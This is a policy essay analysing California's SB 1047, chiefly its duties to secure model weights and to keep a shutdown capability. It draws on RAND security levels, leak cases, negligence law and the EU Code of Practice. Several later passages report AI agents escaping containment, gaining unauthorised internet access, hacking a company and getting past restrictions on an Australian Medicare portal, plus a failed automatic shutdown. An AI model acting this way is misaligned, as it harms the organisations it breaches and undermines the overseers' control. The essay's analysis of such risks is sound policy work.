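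Wiener rested the security case on testing, which made it weaker than it looks. If a test shows that a model would help someone build a weapon, the developer can add safeguards, but a thief with a copy of the weights can avoid most of them. Anyone who values testing for national security therefore has a reason to want the weights guarded too, and SB 1047 had a clause on this that Wiener could have cited.

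### Two endorsements from former defence officials

Wiener attached statements by two people with long federal experience. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In his statement, quoted in Payment Expert's *CA Senator defends ‘highly reasonable’ SB 1047 AI bill against OpenAI concerns* (2024), he welcomed a bill that "picks up where the White House Executive Order on AI left off" and said it dealt practically with "the most dangerous, near-term potential risks to civil society and national security". He also expected it to lay the groundwork for talks between the industry and federal, state and local governments.

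Shanahan's support is some evidence against OpenAI's view, because he had run the military's AI centre and saw a state law on these risks as a continuation of federal policy rather than an intrusion on it. But he did not name any particular duty or explain how any of them would make the country safer, so his statement adds authority to the argument but no new reasoning.

The other endorsement came from Andrew Weber, a former Assistant Secretary of Defense who had been responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes. Kwon wanted to leave all three kinds of weapon to federal agencies. Weber's statement appears to have been about the country's adversaries stealing a powerful model. If so, it was closer to an argument for protecting weights than anything Wiener or Shanahan wrote that month.

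Both men had left the government and did not speak for it. Their endorsements are reason to think that the bill made sense to people who knew the threats, but they are little evidence of whether serving federal officials wanted California's help.

### The argument in five premises

The full argument for the weight-security duty runs as follows:

1. If a hostile state or group stole the weights of a frontier model, the theft would harm the nation.
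2. Developers left to themselves protect their weights less than the nation needs, because other people bear part of the loss.
3. A legal duty would lead developers to protect their weights better.
4. No federal law already imposed such a duty.
5. A state duty would not obstruct what the federal government does or plans to do.

It would follow that the state duty serves national security, provided that it does not cost the country more security in some other way.

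Supporters made most of the case that theft would be harmful by warning about misuse in general. When Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, his office listed cybersecurity among the basic precautions that developers would have to take. After the veto, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* cited a survey in which 73% of AI researchers expressed substantial or extreme concern that AI would fall into the hands of dangerous groups. Anthropic told Governor Newsom that its work with experts on biological defence and hacking pointed to serious misuse within perhaps one to three years. However, a dangerous group that can open an account does not have to steal the model, so the case for preventing theft also depends on the fact that a thief gets the model without the developer's controls. That point is easy to add, and Weber may have made it.

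Supporters distrusted the companies, but that does not by itself show that developers protect their model weights too little, because developers have a strong commercial motive to keep their most valuable asset from thieves. Wiener called voluntary commitments unenforceable and said that they "rarely work out well for the public". Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said that most voters do not trust companies to put safety first on their own.

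A developer's financial motive to protect its model weights covers only its own losses. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $3 billion, and an extra security measure costing $30 million a year would lower the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. The measure would save the developer an expected $20 million a year, so a developer that considers only its own finances would not pay for it. But it would save the country as a whole an expected $50 million a year, more than it costs. These figures are invented, but whenever outsiders bear some of the loss, there can be measures that are worth buying for the country and not for the company. A careful developer may therefore spend heavily on security and still spend too little for the country as a whole.

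The size of the shortfall depends on the outsiders' share of the loss, which nobody can measure directly. That share should grow as models become more useful for attacks, because a stolen model could then do outsiders more damage. It would be close to zero for a model that only writes advertising copy.

Supporters asserted in general terms that a legal duty would change developers' behaviour. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, asked for "legislation with real teeth", and Wiener contrasted binding rules with promises. But according to a review by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), supporters also reassured critics that the bill's standard of reasonable care echoed existing law, which raises the question of what the bill would have added.

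The best answer is that SB 1047 would have changed who could enforce the standard, and when. In an ordinary negligence case, someone sues after being harmed and has to prove that the defendant's carelessness caused the harm. The victim of a cyberattack would rarely be able to show which model the attackers had used, let alone how they got it. If a foreign intelligence service has copied the weights but not yet used them, no outsider has been harmed and there may be nobody who can sue. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General act on weak security before any theft or attack. But the more supporters rely on this answer, the less they can claim that the bill merely restated existing law.

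Another doubt was whether developers could do what the duty required. *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, the forum post that attacked an earlier draft, argues that no company can keep out a patient and skilled adversary. If that is right, a duty to protect against such adversaries would mostly produce lawsuits, but it could still be useful because better defences can delay a thief or make the theft more expensive. Whether developers could comply was still the right question to raise, and few other opponents raised it.

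Supporters' clearest point was that there was no federal duty to protect model weights. In his response to the veto, Wiener said that companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". He was referring to AI legislation in general and the paralysis of Congress. An older rule, such as an export control, may already have required developers to guard their weights to some degree, but nobody in the exchange with OpenAI looked into that.

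Supporters said much less about whether a state duty could interfere with federal efforts. Shanahan expected cooperation, and Wiener's office had announced in February that the bill would build on the work of a new NIST consortium by writing its best practices into California law. These statements show a willingness to cooperate, but they do not answer Kwon's point that two governments with the same aim can still compete for the same people.

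### The opponents' best case

Even if all five premises were true, SB 1047 could still have weakened national security if its other effects did more harm than better-guarded weights did good. The opponents' arguments fit together best as a case for this possibility. In that case, American security depends partly on American companies staying ahead of foreign competitors, especially China's. A law that makes developers cautious about releasing models, sends talent elsewhere and diverts effort to compliance will shrink that lead. Other countries' models will then become the most advanced, and no American regulator, state or federal, has power over their developers.

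The California Chamber of Commerce, a business association, argued in *Artificial Intelligence* that the bill would hold back the technologies that could defend people against dangerous models built elsewhere. If that were right, the bill would have weakened the national security it was meant to serve. For example, a power company under attack by a foreign AI model needs a good American model to find and repair its weaknesses.

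In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren pointed out that smaller companies can use advanced models because bigger companies release them openly. She expected SB 1047 to reduce open release by making the original developer liable for what others did with a model. CalChamber (2024) quoted Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI scientist, who argued that a "kill switch" would discourage university students and researchers who already have far less data and computing power than the big companies. Applied to national security, their argument would be that a country's future experts train on the models they can get, and that foreign models will fill the gap if American developers stop publishing theirs.

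Li's objection to the kill switch does not apply to the final text, which limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. Lofgren's objection about liability is harder to dismiss. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a cautious company might have withheld a model because it could not be sure how a court would later judge the risk.

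Eight members of Congress, including Lofgren and Ro Khanna, also warned Newsom about losing companies. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) quotes their fear that developers would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California". Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "more harmful than helpful". Wiener replied to OpenAI that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so moving the headquarters would achieve nothing. His reply did not address the fear that companies would keep their models out of the state, which could have let them avoid the bill. A large developer would be unlikely to give up a market the size of California's, though both this and the opponents' warning are guesses about business decisions.

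Little of the argument about China bears on the duty to guard weights. A developer that loses its best model to a Chinese agency has lost part of the lead that opponents wanted to preserve. Anyone who cares about that lead therefore has a reason to favour weight security, and would have to oppose SB 1047 for its other duties, such as those on testing and release. A security duty can still slow research, because engineers work with the weights every day and strict controls get in their way. An opponent could fairly have argued that a standard designed to stop foreign spies would slow American laboratories more than the added security justified, but Kwon did not argue this.

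The warning about fragmented rules is also somewhat less convincing. A developer that keeps its weights in one system would normally secure it to the strictest standard that applies, which would also satisfy the more lenient states. The developer would face more paperwork and more definitions, but its weights would be no less safe unless two states demanded incompatible measures. That is possible but not very likely when the standard is simply "reasonable".

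On expertise, by contrast, OpenAI could have made a stronger argument than it did. To judge whether a company's defences are appropriate against a foreign intelligence service, an official should know how that service operates. Much of this knowledge is classified, and a state attorney general usually lacks it. The bill required California to draw on federal guidance, but guidance written for the public leaves out classified information. Enforcement could also have created a risk, because the Attorney General could have asked for a developer's unredacted protocol. A protocol that describes how a company guards its weights is useful to a thief, and each state office that holds a copy is another place to steal it from. The added risk is modest with one state but would deserve serious attention with twenty.

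Lofgren also objected that the bill addressed "hypothetical risks rather than demonstrable risks" such as discrimination and misinformation. Wiener answered that developers acknowledged the dangers, and that California was considering other bills on the harms she listed. Her objection was stronger in 2024 than it would be now. Attackers have since used AI models against real organisations, and the British and American testing institutes have measured how much better the leading closed models are at hacking than freely available ones. These developments make it more plausible that a stolen model would do damage, but they do not show how likely a theft is.

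Anthropic was more favorable to the bill than OpenAI. It first offered to support SB 1047 if the legislature amended it, and the legislature adopted some of its proposals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain and stopped short of an endorsement. He valued the published safety and security protocols and the clearer standard of care, but disliked some of the state's powers to intervene before any harm had occurred. Those powers matter a great deal for the weight-security duty, because intervening after harm has occurred is too late to prevent a theft.

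### The veto message

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 without adopting OpenAI's argument that the subject should be left to the federal government. In his veto message, he disagreed with people who said California has no role in regulating AI's possible effects on national security. He wrote that a California-only law might well be justified, especially if Congress failed to act, but that it had to be based on empirical evidence.

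Governor Newsom objected to the bill on other grounds. He said it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, more specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, but was glad he agreed that California had "a role to play".

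Newsom's point about size is stronger against the testing duties than against the duty to guard weights. A small model may be dangerous to release, but a foreign state has less reason to steal a model that it could train itself at modest cost. The models most worth stealing are generally those that are expensive to reproduce, and SB 1047 covered these. Newsom's other objection, about the setting in which customers use a model, is also weak against the weight-security duty, because a developer has to secure its weights before anyone knows where a thief would use them. Newsom therefore left the case for that duty largely unanswered, which is not surprising given how little the supporters had said about it.

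### Changes of position since 2024

Wiener sought less in his next bill, SB 53, which followed in 2025 after Newsom had appointed a group of experts to advise on frontier models. Wiener's office presented the bill as a way to turn companies' existing voluntary commitments into law and create a level playing field, and counted cybersecurity protections among the good practices that several developers already had. This argument is more modest than the one for SB 1047. It assumes that the leading companies behave well and that the law should hold them to it, whereas the argument from outsiders' losses implies that even well-run companies will spend too little on security.

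When Newsom signed SB 53, he said the law would protect communities while the AI industry continued to thrive, and that it would build public trust (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). In that statement, he did not repeat the claim from his earlier veto message about a state role in national security.

By early 2026 Wiener was running for the seat in Congress that Pelosi held. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, he attacked federal efforts to displace state AI laws and accused the Trump administration of protecting companies instead of the public. In 2024 he had said that Congress would ideally handle the matter. The two positions are compatible, since one can prefer a federal law and still object when Washington removes state rules without replacing them. He also said that California's next governor might bring back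 the independent audits that SB 53 had dropped. The law had been in force for about a month, and he thought it was too early to judge it.

He judged it more harshly after the summer. OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped containment, gained unauthorized access to the internet and hacked another technology company. Newsom's officials said the incident had not triggered SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Wiener, several AI safety experts and a former OpenAI employee told the site that killing SB 1047 had been a mistake. The former employee estimated, very roughly, that the bill would have advanced state AI policy by about two years.

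The incident is good evidence that SB 53's reporting rules, which generally require a death or an injury, are too narrow. It is weaker evidence for the weight-security duty, because the agents attacked from inside a developer's own systems without anyone having to steal a model. It does weaken one assumption behind OpenAI's 2024 letter, that the country could safely wait for a federal framework while the companies kept their voluntary commitments.

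## Would the duty have kept weights from a capable thief?

SB 1047's security duty would probably have pushed careless developers towards defences that stop criminals and dishonest employees, and it would have made routine state espionage harder. It would not have kept out a foreign power that had made one company's weights a top priority. In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could keep out such a power if the model was connected to the internet, and the bill required only reasonable protections. Most of the duty's value therefore lies between these two cases, and depends on which protections exist, what they cost and how a court would have read "reasonable".

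### RAND's attackers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for RAND by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), is the fullest public account of what it takes to protect weights. They interviewed 32 people, including six information-security specialists from government, eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and two experts on insider threats. They used the interviews and published cases to list 38 ways a thief could reach a model's weights. Some are ordinary hacking, while others involve break-ins, compromised suppliers, or bribery and blackmail of staff. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against other targets.

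The experts then scored how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with ordinary defences. Using a software flaw the victim has neglected to patch scored 3 for amateurs and 5 for states. Using a large stock of flaws nobody else has discovered scored 1 for amateurs and 5 for the strongest states. The scores are rough summaries of opinion, and the experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones.

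Each class of attacker has a matching security level, and each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Scale of the attack | Main protections added |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| **2** | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, encrypted transfers, guarded data centres, outside security tests |
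| **3** | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| **4** | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million, with a state's legal cover and infrastructure | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
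| **5** | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete isolation except for production use, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

Even the upper security levels offer only a good chance of success. Nevo and colleagues write that a level 4 system can "likely" defeat most standard state operations, but only that a level 5 system could plausibly defeat most top-priority ones. The leading states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones, so a developer at level 4 could likely stop most state operations, though not the top-priority ones.

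The hardware limits at level 4 can work even after a thief has got in. If a device restricts all data leaving the machines that hold a 2-terabyte model to 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, copying the whole file out would take about 185 days. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, and others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Part of the disagreement must come from scale. At four bytes per token, a line of that speed carries about 31,000 tokens a second, which would serve several hundred people at once. A company with millions of users would need many such lines, and a thief could use each of them to send out part of the model.

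A company can encrypt its main copy of the weights perfectly and still lose them through a forgotten backup or a bribed engineer. An auditor or court judging whether a developer's protections were adequate would therefore have had to assess them all together.

RAND published its security levels while SB 1047 was before the legislature, and the bill did not mention them. The bill's definition of an advanced persistent threat fits the attackers at levels 4 and 5, and perhaps the best criminal groups at level 3. For a model dangerous enough to interest a foreign intelligence service, the bill therefore implied level 4 security, to the extent that this was reasonable.

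### What companies can reach without government help

The first two levels consist mainly of good industry practice applied without gaps, and RAND's experts largely agreed about them. Nevo and colleagues also listed urgent steps for frontier companies, such as moving all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access and hiring outsiders to attempt a theft. Most of the steps were feasible within about a year, but the companies had not yet fully carried them out. This is good evidence that there was room for a legal duty to improve security in 2024, because the missing measures were conventional and companies could take them without the government.

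Level 4 requires much more. The company must accept slower and less convenient research, may have to change how it builds data centres, and needs security staff who have dealt with intelligence agencies. It should also use confidential computing, which shields the weights inside protected hardware even while the model runs. The experts strongly favoured this technique, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for large-scale use.

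In 2024 RAND described level 5 as "currently not possible" and expected that companies would need help from the national security community to reach it. The work might take five years. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) was more hopeful about data centres that only run finished models. It proposes level 5 centres divided into separate zones, joined by devices that let data flow in one direction only, and concludes that proven technologies would be enough to build them now. Because these centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

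These data centres would not protect a model during training, when engineers change it every day. SB 1047's duty began before training and covered every copy the developer controlled, so a developer that kept its finished model in one would still have had to guard partly trained copies elsewhere. The 2024 judgement has therefore changed less for ordinary commercial development than the newer report might suggest.

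Others are trying to close the gap. In May 2026 Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first version of a standard for AI data centres at level 5, written with researchers' productivity in mind. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project in which more than 50 people from AI laboratories, government, chip makers and data centre operators are working towards a standard and a technical plan. Nevo, lead author on the 2024 report, goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and proposes a national effort to reach that level.

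Some of the help companies want can come only from a government with an intelligence service. For *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues interviewed people from federal agencies, AI companies and the security industry. The useful forms of support they identified included shared intelligence about attackers, government teams that test defences by imitating attackers, and programmes for vetting staff. California could have required a developer to prepare for foreign spies, but could not have shared what American intelligence knew about those spies. A state duty at levels 4 and 5 therefore relies partly on federal cooperation that the state cannot order.

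### How well developers protect their weights

Developers have published many promises about security but much less evidence. Mitch and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on at least six different sets of standards and guidance in their published frameworks, and that companies differ on which abilities should trigger stronger protection. Some companies have been less open about their approach, and Meta's chief AI scientist at the time dismissed fears about advanced AI as "preposterously ridiculous". Former employees of frontier companies have also described a lax attitude to security, which they attribute to the wish to move fast. They may have grievances, but they also know things that outsiders cannot check.

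Companies raise their defences when they judge a model more dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections because it could not rule out that its newest Claude model would help someone develop biological weapons. It described the security measures as a defence against sophisticated non-state attackers, which corresponds roughly to RAND's level 3. Google tightened its security after finding that a Gemini model was close to being able to assist damaging cyberattacks.

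Outside estimates from 2026 put the industry's security at about the same level or lower. The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls the security of frontier companies "broadly equivalent" to level 3, which means they can disrupt criminal groups and insiders but not states. *After Mythos*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, holds that most frontier companies remain vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states. If IAPS is right, most of them have not reached level 3, which requires stopping such criminals. The two estimates may describe different companies, since the best-defended developer could easily be a level above the typical one.

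Neither estimate is as authoritative as a published audit, and outsiders have few ways to improve on them. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared companies' public documents, measure by measure, with the security practices in a draft European code. This is a sensible way to find out what companies promise, but a company's actual security may be worse than its documents suggest, or better if it keeps its best defences secret.

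A company's security level can also fall without any change in its defences. Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with modest resources. If ten criminals can soon do what once took a hundred state employees, protections that met level 3 in 2024 will no longer meet it. SB 1047 would have accounted for this by requiring developers to re-evaluate their protections every year.

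### Leaks and thefts on record

RAND knew in 2024 of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked and could not be recovered. The clear case is LLaMA, which Meta shared with approved researchers in February 2023. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. The other case involved the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that a customer's employee had leaked an older model. In both cases the developer had given copies to others, so nobody had to break into its servers to get the weights.

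SB 1047 would not have covered LLaMA. The largest version of LLaMA had 65 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, that took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the bill's threshold. The duty applied only to copies "controlled by" the developer, which would have been very important for a larger model shared in the same way. Meta could have argued that it no longer controlled a copy on a university's computer, and the Attorney General could have answered that a reasonable company controls who receives a copy.

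The intrusion at OpenAI in early 2023 did not involve weights, as far as anyone has reported. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. Press reports said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The public learned of the intrusion only in the summer of 2024. Even SB 1047 might not have required OpenAI to report it, because the bill's list of reportable incidents covered stolen weights but not stolen research secrets.

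Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, also took trade secrets rather than model weights. He copied confidential files on the company's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers while he was building ties with technology companies in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. But his case shows that an employee with ordinary access could remove valuable files from a company with some of the best security staff in the world. RAND's level 3 is partly meant to stop such employees.

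In the most recent case in this group, a group of unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day the company began a limited release, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. They used access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. Access of this kind lasts only until the company notices and withdraws it.

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights from the developer's own servers. A sceptic can fairly take this as a sign that such thefts are rarer than the warnings imply. It is decent evidence that criminals have seldom stolen these weights, since criminals who had would probably try to sell them or demand a ransom, and the public would hear about it. For states the evidence is weak, because intelligence services have every reason to keep their thefts secret. Several national security experts told RAND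 that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### "Reasonable" protection against a state

Nobody litigated SB 1047, but American courts have long had to decide what "reasonable" means. Under Judge Learned Hand's test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the likelihood of harm multiplied by its size. Fifteen years earlier, in the *T.J. Hooper* case, the owners of two tugboats without working radios had argued that few other tugs carried them. Hand's court rejected this defense because a whole industry may be careless. SB 1047 similarly made a comparison with other developers relevant but not conclusive.

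The harm counted in Hand's test includes harm to other people, so a developer could not have defended weak security for its weights by showing that better security would have cost more than the company itself stood to lose.

The thief's identity would not have settled whether a developer had breached the duty. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax through a software flaw that the company had failed to patch, although a fix existed. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by federal agencies and states. In 2020 the Justice Department charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft. A settlement sets no precedent, but the case suggests how a state attorney general would proceed against an AI developer whose weights a foreign government had stolen. The attorney general would point to a missing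 basic protection and would not need to prove that the company could have kept out a foreign military.

A developer that had reached level 3 would have been much harder to sue. If a foreign agency had stolen its weights by a route open only to states, the Attorney General would have had to show that some level 4 protection was available, affordable and likely to help. RAND's experts disagreed about this. Some thought the level 3 measures would suffice against anyone, and others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The developer's lawyer could have called experts from either group, because stopping at level 3 was reasonable if it was enough or if nothing more would help. Only experts who thought that level 3 was not enough, but that more protection would help, could have supported the Attorney General's case.

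Vague duties are also hard to turn into court orders. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Trade Commission order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the order demanded a reasonable security programme without saying what the company had to do. That ruling would not have bound a California court, but an Attorney General seeking an injunction would have been wise to ask for specific protections. These could have come from RAND's benchmarks, although Nevo and colleagues warn that the benchmarks are not a standard and that each organisation should adapt them.

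### The objection that nobody can keep such attackers out

Critics of SB 1047 doubted that any company could do what the duty seemed to ask. Past attacks support their doubt, since RAND's list of well-defended victims includes American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. A former FBI director implied that China employs more than 175,000 hackers. Every developer also depends on software and people that it does not fully control. Companies that sell security products usually disclaim liability in their contracts, so if a product fails, only the developer is liable to the state. The bill voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers, but it did not make security vendors share that liability.

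The bill's defenders argued persuasively that a developer broke the duty by leaving out reasonable protections, whether or not anyone stole the weights. A large company can also negotiate with its vendors and buy insurance, which would give the insurer a financial stake in the quality of the company's defences.

The objection is also based on the strongest possible state attacks, but states that can run a handful of top-priority operations run many more ordinary ones. Even defences that only increase the resources needed for a theft will make an agency drop some of its targets. Delaying a theft also helps, because a stolen model's lead over freely available ones shrinks within months.

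These replies answer only part of the objection. Because the main civil penalty depended on listed consequences or an imminent threat, many cases would have reached court only after a theft, when everyone knew how the thief had got in. A protection that seemed optional beforehand would then have looked essential. The developer's best defence would have been records from before the theft, and the bill encouraged companies to keep them by making the rigour and documentation of their risk management relevant to whether they had taken reasonable care. Large companies could afford to keep such records, but they might have put effort into them that should have gone into security.

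Critics also complained that thieves could get in through the yearly auditor, since staff open messages from their auditor without much thought. This is a real danger, and Nevo and colleagues include vendors with access to information among their 38 routes. But companies already give sensitive information to law firms, accountants and testers, and can control what an auditor receives and where. An audit that found one forgotten copy of the weights would probably reduce the risk of theft by more than it added.

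### The European Union's security goal

The European Union defines sufficient security differently. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an adequate level of cybersecurity, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and other independent experts, explains how to comply. A developer that signs the code must set a "security goal" naming the attackers its protections are meant to stop. These must include outsiders not working for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer should expect given what its models can do.

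The security goal must state which attackers a particular developer has to be ready for, a question SB 1047 left to the courts. A regulator can then check the developer's protections against that goal. The Code also lists specific protections and lets a signatory replace one only with something that achieves the same purpose, so it gives companies clearer instructions than the word "reasonable" does. However, it demands less protection against states. SB 1047 named advanced persistent threats, whereas under the Code a developer must prepare for a foreign intelligence service only if it should expect an attack from one. An earlier draft of the Code tied the minimum to RAND's level 3, which also does not cover state attackers.

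The Code exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This makes sense, because a thief would gain little by stealing one. SB 1047's security duty had no such exemption. A developer could have asked a court to accept weaker protections for an outdated model as "appropriate", but could not have been sure the court would agree.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance with the Act in other ways. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees the Code's safety and security chapter as a minimum standard that may shape expectations worldwide. The European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's global annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company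 with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with SB 1047's cap of $10 million for a first violation on a $100 million model.

### An invented example of the costs

The difference in penalties matters because a developer compares the price of security with what it stands to lose. In an invented example, a developer can pay $60 million for protections that reduce the chance of a theft from 10 percent to 4 percent over the period they cover. A theft would cost the developer $500 million and society as a whole, including the developer, $3 billion.

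| | Developer | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss at a 10% chance of theft | $50 million | $300 million |
| Expected loss at a 4% chance of theft | $20 million | $120 million |
| Saving from better security | $30 million | $180 million |
| Cost of better security | $60 million | $60 million |
| Net result | $30 million worse off | $120 million better off |

A developer that considered only its own finances would not buy the protections, although their value to society is three times their price. Under Hand's test, the company should buy them because they cost much less than the harm they would probably prevent.

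SB 1047's civil penalty would not have changed the developer's decision. This holds even if every theft from a careless developer led to the maximum penalty for a first violation, and a developer that spent the $60 million counted as compliant and paid no penalty after a theft. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum is $10 million, so a 10 percent chance of theft makes the expected penalty $1 million. For a $1 billion model, the expected penalty is $10 million. Better security would then save the developer $31 million or $40 million in all, still less than the $60 million it costs.

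The penalty would have been large enough only for a much more expensive model. With these odds, the training run would have to use $3 billion of computing power for a first-violation penalty to make up the missing $30 million. For a later violation, where the penalty is capped at 30 percent, the figure is $1 billion. Tying the penalty to training costs also serves the duty's purpose poorly, because the harm from a theft depends on what the model can do, and training a model to a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper.

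The Attorney General could also have sought damages, which might have done more. In the example, outsiders bear $2.5 billion of the loss. If a careless developer expected to pay just 12 percent of that after a theft, or $300 million, its expected damages would be 10 percent of $300 million, or $30 million, which is the missing amount. But it would have been hard to prove that an attack had involved the stolen copy, and the bill did not say whose losses the Attorney General could recover. A developer could therefore reasonably have expected to pay much less than 12 percent.

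A start-up might also have had too little money to pay. The bill partly addressed this by letting a court make other companies in the same group pay if the group had unreasonably arranged its structure to avoid liability. That would have helped when a poor subsidiary had a rich parent, but not when the whole group was small.

A court could issue an injunction even if no one had traced an attack or stolen the weights. If the Attorney General had discovered the weak protections and a judge had ordered the developer to fix them, the company would have had to spend the $60 million after all. It might also have lost revenue. If the order kept a model that would earn $1 billion a year off the market for one month during repairs, the delay would cost about $83 million in revenue, more than the protections. A developer that expected such an order would have done better to buy the protections at the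 start.

The injunction is therefore the strongest of the bill's remedies in this example, if the state learns of weak security in time. Audits would have supplied much of that information. Employees could have supplied more, because the bill protected those who, with reasonable cause, told the Attorney General that their employer was breaking its security duty. An engineer who knows about an unguarded copy of the weights may reveal it sooner than a yearly audit would.

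It is less certain that the state could have acted on what it learned. Mitch and colleagues studied how the United States enforces security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that such schemes need a capable institution in charge, clear requirements, compliance checks and means of enforcement. Security gaps become more frequent where any of these is weak. SB 1047 had serious checks and a reasonable range of remedies, but its requirement was vague and its enforcer was a state law office with no particular expertise in foreign espionage. The scheme that Mitch and colleagues rate highest for security also has government inspectors and testers who try to break in. SB 1047 relied instead on private auditors, who faced a civil penalty of at most $50,000 for a first violation if they deliberately or recklessly broke the audit rules.

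## What could a required shutdown capability add to national security?

SB 1047's shutdown duty could have helped when an intruder, or the model itself, misused computers that the developer still controlled, but not when a stolen model was running on a thief's computers. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 give some idea of how much it could have helped. In July the company took far longer to notice the problem than to start containing it. In September it noticed within minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed.

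### Four situations

The shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, so a full shutdown would have cut off the developer's customers while leaving a thief able to run a stolen copy. It would not have interrupted a theft in progress either, because a model's weights can still be copied from storage when the model isn't running. To stop the copying, the developer has to cut off access to the storage, which falls under the security duty.

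Shutdown is more useful against an intruder who works inside the developer's systems. Suppose a foreign agency obtains an engineer's login and uses an unreleased model on the developer's machines to plan attacks. If the agency has no copy of the model, the developer can end the misuse completely. Cancelling the login is enough if the developer knows which one the agency is using. A full shutdown is for cases where the developer doesn't know, or where the intruder may have altered the model.

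A model under the developer's control may also act outside its instructions, which becomes a diplomatic matter if it breaks into another government's systems. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, but the Australian authorities did not learn of the breach until September. Once someone notices, shutdown stops such a model as long as it depends on the developer's machines, but it does not undo what the model has already done.

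Finally, a customer might train or run a dangerous model on rented computers. A customer that trained a covered model would have been its developer, with a duty to be able to shut it down, but a hostile customer would not use that ability. The bill also placed a separate duty on operators of computing clusters, who can cut such a customer off. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes a June version that covered only machines used for training. The final text added machines used to run models, but renting a few dozen chips to run a finished model would still not have triggered the duty. The operator would also have needed a reason to act, and a company that rents out machines often cannot see what a customer's model is doing.

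### What a prompt shutdown involves

A large model runs in many places at once. To halt training, engineers cancel the job and disable any program that would restart it from the last saved copy. To stop serving customers, they shut down the identical copies that answer requests and revoke the keys customers' software uses to connect. They also need to stop any experimental versions researchers are running.

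The duty covered copies held by cloud companies hosting the model for the developer only if the developer "controlled" those copies. A contract that let the developer withdraw the model at any time would have been good evidence of control. To act promptly, the developer would need that contractual right and a contact at the cloud company who could be reached at any hour. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that the bill prescribed no particular method of shutdown.

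The bill required developers to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, because a sudden shutdown can do damage. An electricity company, for example, might use a model to watch its network for intruders, and would lose that protection when the developer switched the model off. A careful developer would plan for this by stopping its own research first, warning such customers, or moving them to an older model.

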